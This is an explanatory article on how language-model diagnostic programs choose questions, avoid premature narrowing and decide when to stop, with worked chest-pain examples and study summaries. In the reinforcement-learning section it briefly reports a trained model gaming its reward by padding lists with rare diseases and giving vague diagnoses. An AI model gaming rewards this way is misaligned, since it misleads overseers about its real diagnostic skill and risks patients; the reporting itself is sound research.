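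Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes, developed the idea further. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) presents Pathfinder as one of a growing number of systems built on probability and decision theory. *Diagnostic Strategies in the Hypothesis-Directed PATHFINDER System* (Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues) describes how the program selects questions and justifies each one to the pathologist. Few of the newer systems justify their questions to users. Pathfinder also motivated work on looking more than one question ahead, including *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1993), which proposes an approximate method for valuing several observations together.

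The drawback of decision theory is that someone has to supply the losses. Few clinicians would comfortably state how many needless emergency visits equal one missed heart attack, and two clinicians might give very different answers. Calculating entropy requires only the probabilities, which may be why so many recent systems use it. But ranking questions by entropy alone still implies a judgement about losses, since it treats confusing reflux with a heart attack as no worse than confusing it with a strained muscle.

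### How MedClarify chooses

MedClarify, whose update step is described in the previous section, chooses its questions with a version of information gain. After the language model lists five candidate conditions, it writes five questions. Four of these each compare the leading condition with a different rival, and the model is instructed to look for an answer that would count against the leader and for the rival. The fifth is exploratory and is meant to find conditions not on the list.

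Reflux leads the chest-pain list. Question C could help distinguish it from acute coronary syndrome, question B from pulmonary embolism, and question A from pancreatitis. An exploratory question might be whether the pulse feels different in the two arms, since a difference would point towards aortic dissection, which the list leaves out. Testing the leader in every paired question is a sensible precaution, because an interviewer can easily slip into asking only what would confirm a first guess. However, the program never writes a question specifically to separate the second candidate from the third.

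To score a question, the program prompts the model to write a new list as if the patient had said yes, and another as if the patient had said no. Scoring five questions therefore takes ten calls to the model per turn. The program then compares the entropy of the two new lists with the entropy of the current one. It uses the formula above, except that it gives yes and no a weight of one half each, however likely they are.

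On the chest-pain figures, equal weights move question C into first place and drop question B from first to last:

| Question | Gain with the real chances of yes and no | Gain with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.096 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.153 | 0.038 |
| C | 0.134 | 0.222 |

The change happens because equal weights overcount the unlikely yes. A yes to question C leaves a much more concentrated list, with acute coronary syndrome at 67%, but only 22.5% of patients would give that answer. Equal weights treat it as if half of them would, which overstates the question's benefit. A yes to question B spreads the list out, and equal weights raise the chance of that answer from 14.5% to 50%, which hides most of the benefit of the likely no. The true expected gain is never negative, but the equal-weight version can be, for a question whose rare yes would make all four candidates equally likely.

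MedClarify probably uses equal weights because it has no table of how often patients with each condition would say yes, and so no ready estimate of how likely a yes is. The program could get a rough estimate from the model, though, and that would probably be better than a fixed 50% for questions like these, where most patients would say no.

Information gain makes up only part of MedClarify's full score:

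Score = 0.5 × information gain + 0.35 × divergence + 0.15 × breadth

Divergence is high when a yes and a no would lead to unrelated groups of diseases. To measure it, the program looks up each condition's chapter in the World Health Organization's disease classification and uses similarities between chapters that a language model estimated in advance. This is meant to favour questions that can rule out a whole family of conditions over questions that separate two variants of one condition. Breadth is high when probability remains spread across the list after either answer. Wong and colleagues include it so that the program keeps exploring and doesn't overlook rare conditions, although it conflicts with the first term, which rewards concentrating probability on fewer conditions.

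The other two terms, divergence and breadth, could not put question B back on top if the model returned the same four conditions after every imagined answer. Divergence depends on which conditions are on the two lists, not on their probabilities, so it would be the same for all three questions. Breadth is about 0.64 for A and B and 0.55 for C, and its weight is too small for that difference to change the order. In practice, the model may add different conditions after a yes than after a no, and divergence could then determine which question ranks first. Wong and colleagues varied each weight in turn and found that overall performance changed little.

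### What better questions added

Wong and colleagues publish a dialogue that starts from the same complaint as the running example. A 50-year-old man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour, caused by acute pancreatitis. They ran the case with MedClarify and with a simpler program, built on the same language model, which just asks the model for a question that would help rule out conditions on its list. The simpler program asked ten questions, including two about differences between the arms in pulse or blood pressure but none about the back, and concluded that he had acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify asked first about a deep breath, then about the back, and later about vomiting and alcohol, and it reached pancreatitis. Neither program asked whether exertion brought the pain on, a surprising omission for a middle-aged man with chest pain.

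Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 written cases: 170 from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 129 from a collection called MediQ and 170 from another called MedQA. In the hardest version, the program began with only the patient's demographic details and main symptom, and could ask up to ten questions. With Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, MedClarify ranked the right diagnosis first 5.7 percentage points more often than a simpler program that asked unguided questions, and 26.9 points more often than the model alone with no questions. Across all the cases, that works out at roughly 43% correct for MedClarify, 38% for unguided questions and 16% for no questions.

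Asking questions at all therefore accounted for about 21 of the 27 points, and MedClarify's question choice and update step together added the rest. MedClarify also used fewer questions, 8.96 per case compared with 9.81.

MedClarify helped stronger models less. On the MediQ cases, DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest with unguided questions and went from 33.3% to 41.1% with MedClarify. Llama 3.3 went from 41.2% to 46.1%, and GPT-5.1 from 48.1% to 50.4%. GPT-5.1's gain amounts to three of the 129 cases. The method may not help the much stronger models of late 2026 by a similar amount, though they might do better with questions they chose themselves.

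The simulated patients were also easier to interview than real ones. The program playing the patient had the full case file, and Wong and colleagues assumed it would give clear yes-or-no answers. Another component removed replies such as "I am not sure" before they reached the written case. Real patients hedge, contradict themselves and mention things nobody asked about. Wong and colleagues accept that their figures may overstate performance outside the simulation. They did not check whether the questions were clinically appropriate or safe to ask.

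### Steering too early

A program can choose questions without calculating anything if it shows its list to the language model and tells it to ask something that separates the candidates. Sanghvi and colleagues tested this instruction and several others in their work on MeDxAgent. They used 4,421 written cases and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with up to 20 turns per interview. The basic system, in which the questioner never receives the list, was right in 47.1% of cases.

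Two instructions about the order of questions raised that figure to 51.7%. One told the questioner to ask for age and sex in the first turn. The other told it how many turns remained and advised it to screen broadly in early turns and save the most discriminating questions for late ones. The first instruction helped more. The basic system had defaulted to adult diseases in 39 cases involving children, and asking for age and sex first corrected the mistake. Age and sex change the Bayesian prior probability of almost every condition, so it helps to know them before weighing other evidence.

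The researchers then gave the questioner the list and told it to ask questions that would separate the candidates. The result depended on when they did this.

| When the questioner begins using the list | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 34.7% |
| Turn 5 | 50.4% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% |
| Never (the improved instructions only) | 51.7% |

Starting at turn 10 gained about one point, while starting at turn 2 lost 17. Sanghvi and colleagues attribute the loss to weak early guesses that bias everything after them. The list holds only three candidates, and after one turn, which covers age and sex, it is little more than a guess based on the opening complaint. If all three are wrong, a question that separates them perfectly is wasted. The formula for expected information gain has the same problem because it measures uncertainty only among the conditions on the list.

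This seems to conflict with the MedClarify results, since MedClarify uses its list from the first turn and still gains accuracy. Its list is longer, its questions are meant to disprove the leading diagnosis, and one in five of the questions it considers is exploratory. Any of these features might protect it. The two teams also used different cases and simulated patients, and nobody has compared the methods side by side. The safest conclusion is that a program should keep asking some broad questions until the right condition has had a chance to enter its list.

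Sanghvi and colleagues also added a component that names the missing evidence, such as a laboratory result that would support or rule out a candidate condition. Used alone, it made the simulated patient say "I don't know" much less often, but accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.6% because the extra questions tended to support whichever condition was already leading. It helped only alongside three other components: one that rewrites the conversation as a clinical summary, a panel of simulated specialists, and a search through a medical database for diseases that match the symptoms. The complete system, MeDxAgent, reached 57.4%, compared with 55.5% without the missing-evidence component and 66.8% for the same model given the whole case.

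MeDxAgent helped newer models less, adding 2.3 points to Grok-4.1 and 3.0 to DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 10.3 to GPT-4o. On the 988 published case reports in the collection, it lowered both newer models' scores by about five points. As with MedClarify, a method that compensates for poor questioning can reduce the performance of a model that already asks better questions.

### AMIE's list of gaps

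Google's AMIE handles the same problem by dividing the interview into phases. The first version, described in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024 preprint), made a chain of three model calls before every reply. The second call drafted the reply along with questions to fill in missing information and refine the differential, and the third revised the draft.

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of AMIE that keeps a more explicit record, a patient profile that it updates throughout the conversation. The profile includes symptoms present and absent, past illnesses, medicines and a ranked list of gaps in what the system has learned. After some initial general questions, AMIE also starts a differential that the patient does not see. Its next question addresses a gap in the profile or an uncertainty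 in the differential. It can also ask for material such as a photograph of a rash, a second photograph in better light, or an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) if the patient has one.

Once AMIE determines that it has enough information for a reasonable differential diagnosis, it moves to a second phase and asks questions meant to support or refute particular conditions. It then presents a ranked list of five to ten conditions. Its questions therefore go from broad to specific, much as in the better versions of MeDxAgent.

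Saab and colleagues used a separate record, rather than putting all of this into one long set of instructions, because they expected it to give them more control over the conversation and a more reliable account of the system's uncertainty. They later tested the system against primary care doctors. The uncertainty that guides AMIE's questions is a language model's written judgement, not a calculated quantity. For the chest-pain patient, the profile might record that nobody has asked about exertion, but it would not show that question B is worth 0.153 bits and question C 0.134. The written record helps a reviewer because each question should correspond to a gap or doubt that the system had already written down, and anyone with access to the record could check whether it does.

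### Programs trained to seek evidence

Reinforcement learning removes the need to write a rule for choosing questions, because the program learns from rewards which requests are useful. These systems often order examinations instead of interviewing the patient, but the problem of choosing what to find out next is the same.

Qiu and colleagues trained DiagAgent in a simulated hospital, where a second language model, trained on real hospital records, generated a plausible result for each examination DiagAgent requested. That second model receives the patient's final diagnosis, so its results may point to the answer more clearly than real ones would. On test cases from the same source as the training records, the best version of DiagAgent correctly diagnosed 62.6%, about 11 percentage points more than the next-best system.

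DiagAgent averaged 6.7 turns per case, although its reward favoured fewer turns, while DeepSeek-V3 without DiagAgent's training stopped after about 2.5. DiagAgent also requested 52% of the examinations that the real doctors had ordered, more than four times the share of the strongest untrained models. A high share does not prove that each request was informative, because hospital records include routine and unnecessary tests. Doctors also wrote detailed criteria for a good work-up, such as which tests should come first and which dangerous conditions to rule out. On cases from the same source as its training data, DiagAgent earned only 33% of the available points, though this was the best score of any system tested.

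The details of the reward matter a great deal. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a small model on 959 pathology cases. The model lists possible diagnoses, requests examinations, and revises its answer when the results arrive. Its main reward depends on where the right diagnosis stands on the list:

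Reward = e^(−i/τ) ÷ Σ e^(−j/τ)

The position of the right diagnosis is i, and the sum runs over every position j on the list. The setting τ (tau) controls how steeply the reward falls from one position to the next. The researchers set τ to 0.8 for the first list, which gives a reward of about 0.72 when the right diagnosis is first of four and 0.02 when it is last. They raised τ to 1.5 for cases with test results. The reward for ranking the right diagnosis first of four is then only 0.52, but listing it alone still earns 1, so the model learns to commit to a single diagnosis.

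The model receives a bonus of only 0.1 for requesting examinations that a larger language model judges could tell the candidate diagnoses apart. In the first round, moving the right diagnosis from second place to first earns five times as much. The reward therefore trains the model mainly to write a good list of diagnoses, and only secondarily to ask for good evidence.

The model also learned to earn rewards without reasoning better, by adding rare diseases to every list in case one was right and by giving vague diagnoses that could match many conditions. Hua and colleagues added a penalty of 0.3 for contradictions and vagueness. To detect vagueness, they compared each diagnosis with the similar but wrong conditions that the original case report had considered. A diagnosis that matched most of these was too broad to be useful.

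The finished model's first list contained the right diagnosis in 64.8% of test cases, slightly more than several models four to ten times its size. After the examination results came back, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 38.2% of cases, compared with 48.2% for QwQ-32B, a larger general-purpose reasoning model. Hua and colleagues think the small model struggled to use negative results to rule conditions out. DiagAgent's final diagnosis was right in 36.9% of the same pathology cases, so its training on hospital records did not carry over well to a different specialty.

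## Narrowing too early

A program can update its list correctly and still miss the right diagnosis because it stops checking for it. In premature narrowing, the program keeps asking questions but stops testing the alternatives to the leading diagnosis before the answers have made them unlikely. The next section covers premature stopping, in which the interview itself ends too early.

Justified narrowing can look much like narrowing too early. If the chest-pain patient says that a deep breath makes no difference, the probability of pulmonary embolism falls from 10% to 3.5%, which gives the program a reason to focus on other conditions. A program that never asks about breathing lacks that reason, however many other questions it has asked.

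### How a first guess steers the answers

Reflux leads the chest-pain list at 50%. Suppose the program asks three questions about it: whether the patient has had heartburn before, whether large meals bring it on, and whether it leaves a sour taste. Heartburn is common, so patients with the other conditions will often say yes too. If the answers are independent, the chance of a yes to each question might be 80% with reflux and 60% with any of the other three conditions (these figures are also made up). The patient says yes to all three questions.

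| | Reflux | Acute coronary syndrome | Pulmonary embolism | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| After three yeses about reflux | 70% | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| After a further yes to question C (exertion) | 40% | 51% | 7% | 2% |

Each update is correct, and the probability of reflux should have risen. But about one patient in five with acute coronary syndrome would also have answered yes three times, and the three competing conditions are still in their original ratio of 3:1:1 because none of the questions distinguished between them. A single yes to a question about exertion would put acute coronary syndrome first, but the program will never get that answer if it keeps asking about meals.

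The reflux questions have some value. A no to the first would have put acute coronary syndrome ahead, at 40% to 33%. But 70% of patients would say yes, and the expected information gain is only 0.035 bits, compared with 0.153 for question B (the deep breath).

If a program updates its probabilities correctly, asking about its leading diagnosis doesn't raise that diagnosis's probability on average. The probability of reflux after the first question, averaged over yes and no answers, is still 50%. But a program may overrate reflux by counting heartburn, a sour taste and trouble after meals as independent evidence. A program that shows only three candidates would also now have to drop pulmonary embolism or pancreatitis, although it had asked no question aimed at either.

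Clinicians use the term anchoring for holding on to a first hypothesis in this way. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gives five examples from three language models. In one, the patient's lymphoma had probably returned. The model correctly inferred from the patient's medicines that the immune system was suppressed, but it assumed HIV was the cause and spent the first round on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. Another response stayed with infection through all three rounds and missed the underlying cancer. These examples show that recent models make this mistake, but not how often.

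Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also found fixation on early hypotheses when they tested six models in simulated oral examinations. On average, the models made only about two to four requests for history or examination findings before giving a provisional diagnosis. In the researchers' illustrative example, one model misses a heart attack because it skips targeted questions, and another catches it.

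### The opening complaint and the second condition

Patients with two conditions offer a cleaner test, because both diagnoses are correct and a program should pursue both. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated patients with one to four conditions each, with findings drawn from DDXPlus and from a decision algorithm that clinicians use for sick children. A language model asks each patient up to 20 questions, then lists every condition it diagnoses.

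One analysis used 54 cases in which a second condition was as severe as the one behind the opening complaint. Four open models interviewed each patient, giving 216 consultations. After every turn, a separate language model call listed the diagnoses that the transcript supported, without access to the interviewer's hypotheses. Before the first question, these lists included the opening diagnosis more often than the second, by 8 percentage points. By the time the interviewer stopped, the gap was 16 points. The opening diagnosis first appeared after a median of four questions and the second after eleven. The second diagnosis never appeared in 46% of consultations, compared with 31% for the opening one.

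Kesmen and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the interviewers' questions, reasoning that the reader was neutral. That is plausible, but the estimates are rough. The 95% interval runs from 3 to 13 points for the initial gap and from 2 to 29 for the final gap, so the true growth could be small. The reader also starts each transcript with the opening complaint, so it may itself be prone to anchoring.

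A second experiment gives firmer evidence that the opening matters. The researchers created 195 patients, each with two equally severe conditions, and had a model interview each patient twice, opening once with three findings from each condition. GPT-5.6 named the condition behind the opening 65% of the time and the other condition 32%. For Gemma-4, the figures were 58% and 41%. Each patient was interviewed both ways, so differences between the diseases can't explain the gap. But three findings from one condition point to it more strongly than most real complaints do, so the effect on ordinary patients is probably smaller.

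Kesmen and colleagues also separated the effect of poor questions from that of poor use of the answers. They gave GPT-5.6 and a decision tree (a fixed procedure that picks each question from the answers so far) the same menu of 49 questions about seven respiratory conditions. A simple statistical classifier then made a diagnosis from each set of answers. For patients with two conditions, the classifier named exactly the right pair in 73% of cases using answers to the tree's questions, and in 46% using answers to GPT-5.6's. GPT-5.6 asked the full 20 questions in nearly every consultation, while the tree asked about eight. When the researchers added a second illness to a patient, the tree changed its questions, but GPT-5.6 mostly asked the same ones.

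Better questions would solve only part of the problem. Even with the answer to every question on the menu, GPT-5.6 named the exact pair in 26% of cases, compared with 79% for the classifier. The classifier had learned from patients produced by the same generator as the test cases, an advantage no system would have in a clinic.

One possible cause is treating diagnoses as mutually exclusive, so that evidence for one counts against the other. Kesmen and colleagues show that a confident program of this kind also has little reason to keep looking. When the leading condition has probability 1 − ε, with ε no more than one half, the expected information gain of any question obeys this limit:

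Gain ≤ h(ε) + ε × log₂(n − 1)

Here n is the number of candidates, and h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. With reflux at 99% on the four-condition chest-pain list, no question can have an expected information gain above 0.097 bits, even one that would reveal pancreatitis alongside the reflux. A program could avoid this by giving each condition its own probability of being present. The proof concerns an idealised program, and the researchers don't claim that language models work this way internally.

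### A three-week headache

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates premature narrowing with two short dialogues. In both, the patient has had a headache for about three weeks, caused by giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can permanently blind both eyes if untreated. In the first dialogue, the examiner asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain on chewing and changes in vision, the patient confirms these symptoms, and the examiner reaches the right diagnosis. In the second, the examiner asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and wrongly diagnoses a tension headache. The researchers wrote the dialogues as illustrations and did not test any models.

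The questions in the second dialogue fit a tension headache, but the answers did not make arteritis much less likely, because many people with arteritis would also report stress and long hours at a screen. Suppose, using figures that are again invented, that the list starts with tension headache at 80%, migraine at 15% and arteritis at 5%, and that the chance of a yes about stress is 70%, 60% and 50% respectively. A yes would leave arteritis at about 4%. If the chance of jaw pain on chewing were 2% for the first two conditions and 40% for arteritis, a yes to a question about jaw pain would raise arteritis from 5% to 51%.

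MTDiag is a dataset of patient cases that lets software look for this pattern. The software maps each symptom the examiner asks about to a code in a standard medical vocabulary, then checks which diseases have that symptom. Chouayfati and colleagues propose to flag anchoring when all these symptoms belong to one candidate and the examiner explores no plausible alternative. One version of their rule also requires that candidate to be wrong. Without that condition, the rule might also flag the good dialogue, because scalp tenderness, jaw pain and vision changes all point to arteritis. Those questions were useful because they tested a rival of the more obvious diagnosis. To detect that, the software would need the examiner's list of possible conditions at each turn as well as the questions.

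Chouayfati and colleagues also propose a Harm Index, which sorts errors into three tiers. Tier 1 is direct harm, such as recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient's real condition. Tier 2 is delayed care, where the system diagnoses something minor when the patient has an emergency. Tier 3 is failure to give critical advice. The missed arteritis falls in Tier 2.

The index helps compare the consequences of errors, but it can't detect narrow questioning. If the patient really had a tension headache, the second dialogue would count as harmless, even though the examiner took the same risk. Chouayfati and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring can lead to the right diagnosis only if the first hypothesis was correct.

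### Weak opening lists

A program also can't test for a condition that never made its list. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues gave 21 language models 29 teaching cases in stages, from an opening differential diagnosis through testing to a final diagnosis and treatment. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential. They did best on the final diagnosis, where HealthDay (2026) reported failure rates below 40%.

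A model got full credit only if it named every correct option and no incorrect one, so a list with five of the six correct conditions counted as a failure, as did a complete list with one incorrect addition. In a separate analysis of accuracy, the models scored only about 8 points lower on differential questions than on questions about which tests to order.

The failure rates don't show whether the lists were too short, too long or simply different from the answer key. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers where clinicians preserve uncertainty, but no clinicians took the test. The models also didn't interview anyone, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. The results suggest that models are weaker at the start of a case than at the end, and the start is when an interviewing program most needs a good list, but they don't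 establish that models narrow too early.

The study's summary measure, PrIME-LLM, combines accuracy on five types of question. Rao and colleagues plot the five accuracies on the spokes of a radar chart and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect score. This equals the average of the five products of neighbouring accuracies, so a weak result on one type of question lowers two of those products. They designed the measure to reward models that do well throughout a case, since good final diagnoses can hide weak opening lists. Scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78.

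### Remedies

Kesmen and colleagues had already tried the simplest remedy in their instructions. They warned the models that a patient might have several diseases and told them not to stop investigating after finding one likely diagnosis, but GPT-5.6 still neglected the second condition. Requiring more questions didn't help much either. In free-text interviews, GPT-5.6 usually stopped after about seven questions. When the researchers made it continue to 20, the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. For patients with two conditions, its final list contained an average of only 1.3 correct diagnoses.

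In MAI-DxO, Microsoft's five-role panel, "Dr. Challenger" has the job of disagreeing. It also looks for signs of anchoring and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. Three other roles are "Dr. Test-Chooser", which picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading candidates, "Dr. Stewardship", which argues for cheaper ways to get the same information, and "Dr. Checklist", which checks the panel's work for consistency.

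Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, fixed on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test supported the diagnosis, for a total of $795.

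The case shows how much one question about a rival condition can save, but it is weak evidence for having a dedicated challenger. Nori and colleagues credit the idea of poisons to "Dr. Hypothesis", the role that keeps the list, rather than to the challenger. They also chose the case from those in which the panel and the plain model disagreed. The panel did better than the plain model across Microsoft's benchmark, but it added all five roles at once, so the comparison can't show what the challenger contributed. The same language model plays every role, so a condition that the model never generates will probably be missing from the challenger's objections too.

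Exploratory questions like MedClarify's address that gap, but the program's published comparisons don't isolate their effect. In MeDxAgent, the simulated specialists and the database search also bring in new candidates. Sanghvi and colleagues found that removing either one from the complete system lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.4% to 55.7% without the specialists and to 56.0% without the database. Each component reduced accuracy when added alone to a simpler version, partly because it made the program too confident and ended interviews early.

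A third remedy is to prevent the program from dropping a dangerous condition until it has asked about it directly and the probability is low enough. In the reflux example, acute coronary syndrome would still be at 18% after three yes answers, so the program would have to ask about exertion. Even if the patient answered no, the probability would be 11%, far above the imaginary clinic's 2% threshold for emergency care, and the program would send the patient in however likely reflux seemed.

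The baseline programs in *DDXPlus* treated all conditions as equally important. In response, Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave CASANDE a separate reward for severe conditions. They scored it on how well it ruled severe conditions in and out, using the harmonic mean of the two rates. A program that ruled in 90% of the severe conditions that belonged on the list but ruled out only 10% of the others would score just 18%. The measure therefore penalises a program that avoids missing severe conditions by keeping them all on every list. Each extra condition on the list means more questions and possibly more needless referrals. Someone also has to decide which conditions to protect for each complaint, since a list made for chest pain would not have helped the patient with the headache.

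### When early focus makes sense

Focusing early is often efficient, and the think-aloud experiments of the 1970s found that experts do it too. The decision tree in the CLIMB experiment also focused its questions from the start, and about eight of them yielded more information than 20 questions from GPT-5.6.

Models can also narrow too late. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) describes models that continue with general history-taking when the record already contains findings that could narrow the list. In one case, the patient had atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung. The model asked unfocused questions, failed to combine the patient's background with the examination findings, and ended without a diagnosis. Requiring every model to ask broad questions for ten turns would make this problem worse.

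The decision tree could reasonably focus because it had only seven possible conditions to consider and had learned from more than 10,000 training records how patients with each condition answer. A language model with a three-item list based on one opening sentence has neither advantage. This may be why Sanghvi and colleagues' program did much worse when it began using its list at turn 2 than when it waited until turn 10.

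Focusing early therefore makes sense when the list probably contains the right condition and the questions can distinguish the leading diagnosis from its closest rivals, as question C does for reflux and acute coronary syndrome. A program can also reasonably leave an unlikely, minor rival untested, since missing it would do little harm. But it shouldn't leave giant cell arteritis untested, because asking about jaw pain takes a few seconds and a missed diagnosis can cause blindness.

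## Deciding when enough has been asked

After every answer, a program has to decide whether to ask another question or stop. Stopping too soon risks premature closure, while never stopping leaves the patient without a diagnosis. Most programs decide by consulting their own confidence, on an argument that runs like this:

1. The program reports high confidence in its leading diagnosis.
2. When the program reports high confidence, it is usually right.
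3. The program can therefore stop asking.

Anyone who sees the output can check the first statement. The second is a claim about the program's record, which researchers have to test on cases with known diagnoses. Even if it holds, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that the decision requires only a diagnosis that is probably right, which may not be true for a patient with chest pain.

### Whether confidence tracks correctness

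A program is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out to be correct. Researchers often measure the disagreement as expected calibration error. They sort the diagnoses into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct diagnoses, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

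Error = Σ (diagnoses in group ÷ all diagnoses) × |share correct − average confidence|

In an invented example, a program finishes 100 interviews. In 60 of them it reports about 95% confidence and is right 36 times, or 60%. In the other 40 it reports about 70% and is right 26 times, or 65%. The gaps are 35 and 5 points, so the average gap, weighted by number of interviews, is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.23. This average does not show that the program is badly overconfident at 95%, the level at which it would stop asking questions.

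Wong and colleagues measured this error in their tests of MedClarify. A simpler program that asked unguided questions had an error of 0.37 and often stayed confident when it was wrong. MedClarify, with its Bayesian update, had an error of 0.16. The improvement is large, but an average isn't enough to tell whether diagnoses given a 97% probability are right 97% of the time. If the remaining 16-point gap also applied at the top of the scale, they would be right about 81% of the time. A stopping threshold depends on the probability itself, so ranking the candidates sensibly is not enough.

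A low calibration error doesn't make a program's confidence useful for deciding when to stop asking questions. MedClarify was right in roughly 43% of cases in its hardest test. An equally accurate program that reported 43% confidence for every patient would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide when to stop. A program could also be calibrated without learning anything about the patient. If 97% of a clinic's chest-pain patients had reflux, it could report 97% confidence in reflux before asking a question.

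The figures are worse in a test that shows the model one finding at a time. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families on MedEVM, their set of 1,050 published cases. At each turn they read off the probability the model gave to each of ten listed diagnoses. The calibration error, which they report for seven of the models, ranged from 0.31 to 0.78. With extended reasoning turned on, it rose in all seven, to between 0.40 and 0.90.

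For extended reasoning, the researchers read the probabilities after the model had written its argument, and a model that has just argued for option C is almost certain to write "C" next. In the six Qwen models, the leading diagnosis was ahead by 99 points or more on average. Those probabilities probably reflect the conclusion the model had just written more than any uncertainty about the diagnosis.

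Confidence still carries some information about whether a diagnosis is right. Feng and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor to identify wrong diagnoses from the model's confidence and the amount of evidence so far. Given one wrong and one right diagnosis from the same model, it rated the wrong one as riskier 63% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictor improved for seven of the nine models when it also used how inclined the model was to answer rather than wait and how much its probabilities had moved since the previous turn. A reviewer might therefore check whether the list was still shifting when the program stopped, as well as the final percentage.

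A program that can stop asking questions at any turn needs good calibration at every turn. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring calibration error across the turns of a conversation and training an auxiliary model to correct the confidence at each one. A rule that stops the first time confidence passes a threshold will tend to stop on accidental peaks. If random fluctuation gave a program a 5% chance of a false peak at each turn, it would have a 40% chance of at least one in ten turns. A program that followed Bayes' rule with correct likelihoods would not have this problem, but a language model that writes a new percentage each turn might.

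### Stopping rules in use

MedClarify stops when it has used ten turns, when its leading diagnosis passes 97%, or when that diagnosis is more than 85 points ahead of the second. The 97% threshold is redundant, because a diagnosis above 97% is already at least 94 points ahead of the next. On a list of five that adds up to 100%, the 85-point rule can stop the interview when the leader is just above 88%, and always does so once the leader passes 92.5%.

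MedClarify asked an average of 8.96 questions in its hardest test, so the ten-turn limit probably ended most interviews. At the limit it returns its list no matter how uncertain the diagnosis remains, so stopping there isn't evidence that the top diagnosis is correct.

The chest-pain patient would not reach either confidence threshold. With the made-up figures, the highest probability any candidate can reach after questions A, B and C is 71%, for acute coronary syndrome, when the answers are no to A and B and yes to C.

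When a language model decides when to stop asking questions, its stopping point can depend on things unrelated to the patient. In the CLIMB experiments on patients with several conditions, Kesmen and colleagues found that four open models stopped after a median of 8 to 14 questions in one set-up. In the main evaluation, where a counter appeared after each answer, the same models stopped at 17 to 20 and often used every question available. The counter probably acted as a quota.

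A program can avoid relying on confidence by always asking the same number of questions. Sanghvi and colleagues built a version of their program that runs all 20 turns regardless of its 95% threshold, so even patients with obvious conditions get a long interview. *CaRT* (2025) instead trains a separate model to decide when to stop, while a small model asks the questions. This method diagnosed more cases correctly than the other stopping methods compared, including on skin conditions, which were not in its training data.

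*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) separates the two judgements more directly. Its prompt tells a model to reply with one letter instead of answering the medical question: A if the information is sufficient, S if the model should seek more. The program then uses the probabilities of the two letters as a score for sufficiency. A model could then report that reflux is the most likely diagnosis and also that the evidence is not yet sufficient, which a single percentage cannot express.

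### The sufficiency point

Judging whether a program stopped asking questions at the right time requires a reference point that doesn't depend on its own confidence. In MedEVM, Feng and colleagues use the sufficiency point, which they define as the first turn at which the evidence so far rules out every listed diagnosis except the right one.

One study tested the decision to stop on its own, without the questioning. The model receives ten possible diagnoses, and a program reveals the findings from a published case one at a time, in the order of the original report. After each finding, the model must either wait or name a diagnosis. Naming a diagnosis ends the case, and the model fails if it is still waiting after the last finding. Cases have 25.6 findings on average, including symptoms, examinations, scans and laboratory results.

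In one case, a 56-year-old man has had worsening hearing loss in one ear for a year. The first eight findings fit both fluid behind the eardrum and the true diagnosis, a ball of fungus in the middle ear. The ninth, a microscope examination showing a tangle of fungal threads, identifies the fungus, so the sufficiency point is turn 9. A model that guesses fungus at turn 5 gets the diagnosis right but makes a timing error. A wrong answer after turn 9 counts as a diagnostic error, not a timing error.

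The researchers had to mark this point in every case. They began with 75,434 case reports, and GPT-5.4 wrote nine plausible alternatives to each true diagnosis. Three other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6) separately marked the sufficiency point, and the researchers kept a case only if all three chose the same turn and a fourth model confirmed the choice three times. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed a random 200 cases and judged 94% of them accurately annotated. Their own placements of the point usually differed by less than one turn.

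Those checks make the point fairly trustworthy for the cases that remain. But requiring unanimity removes cases in which evidence builds up gradually and experts could reasonably disagree about when it becomes enough. Only 1,810 of 7,472 usable questions passed all the checks, and these probably favour cases settled by one decisive result, like the microscope examination above. The three annotating models also saw the whole sequence, which made the decisive finding easier to recognise than it is for a model receiving findings one by one.

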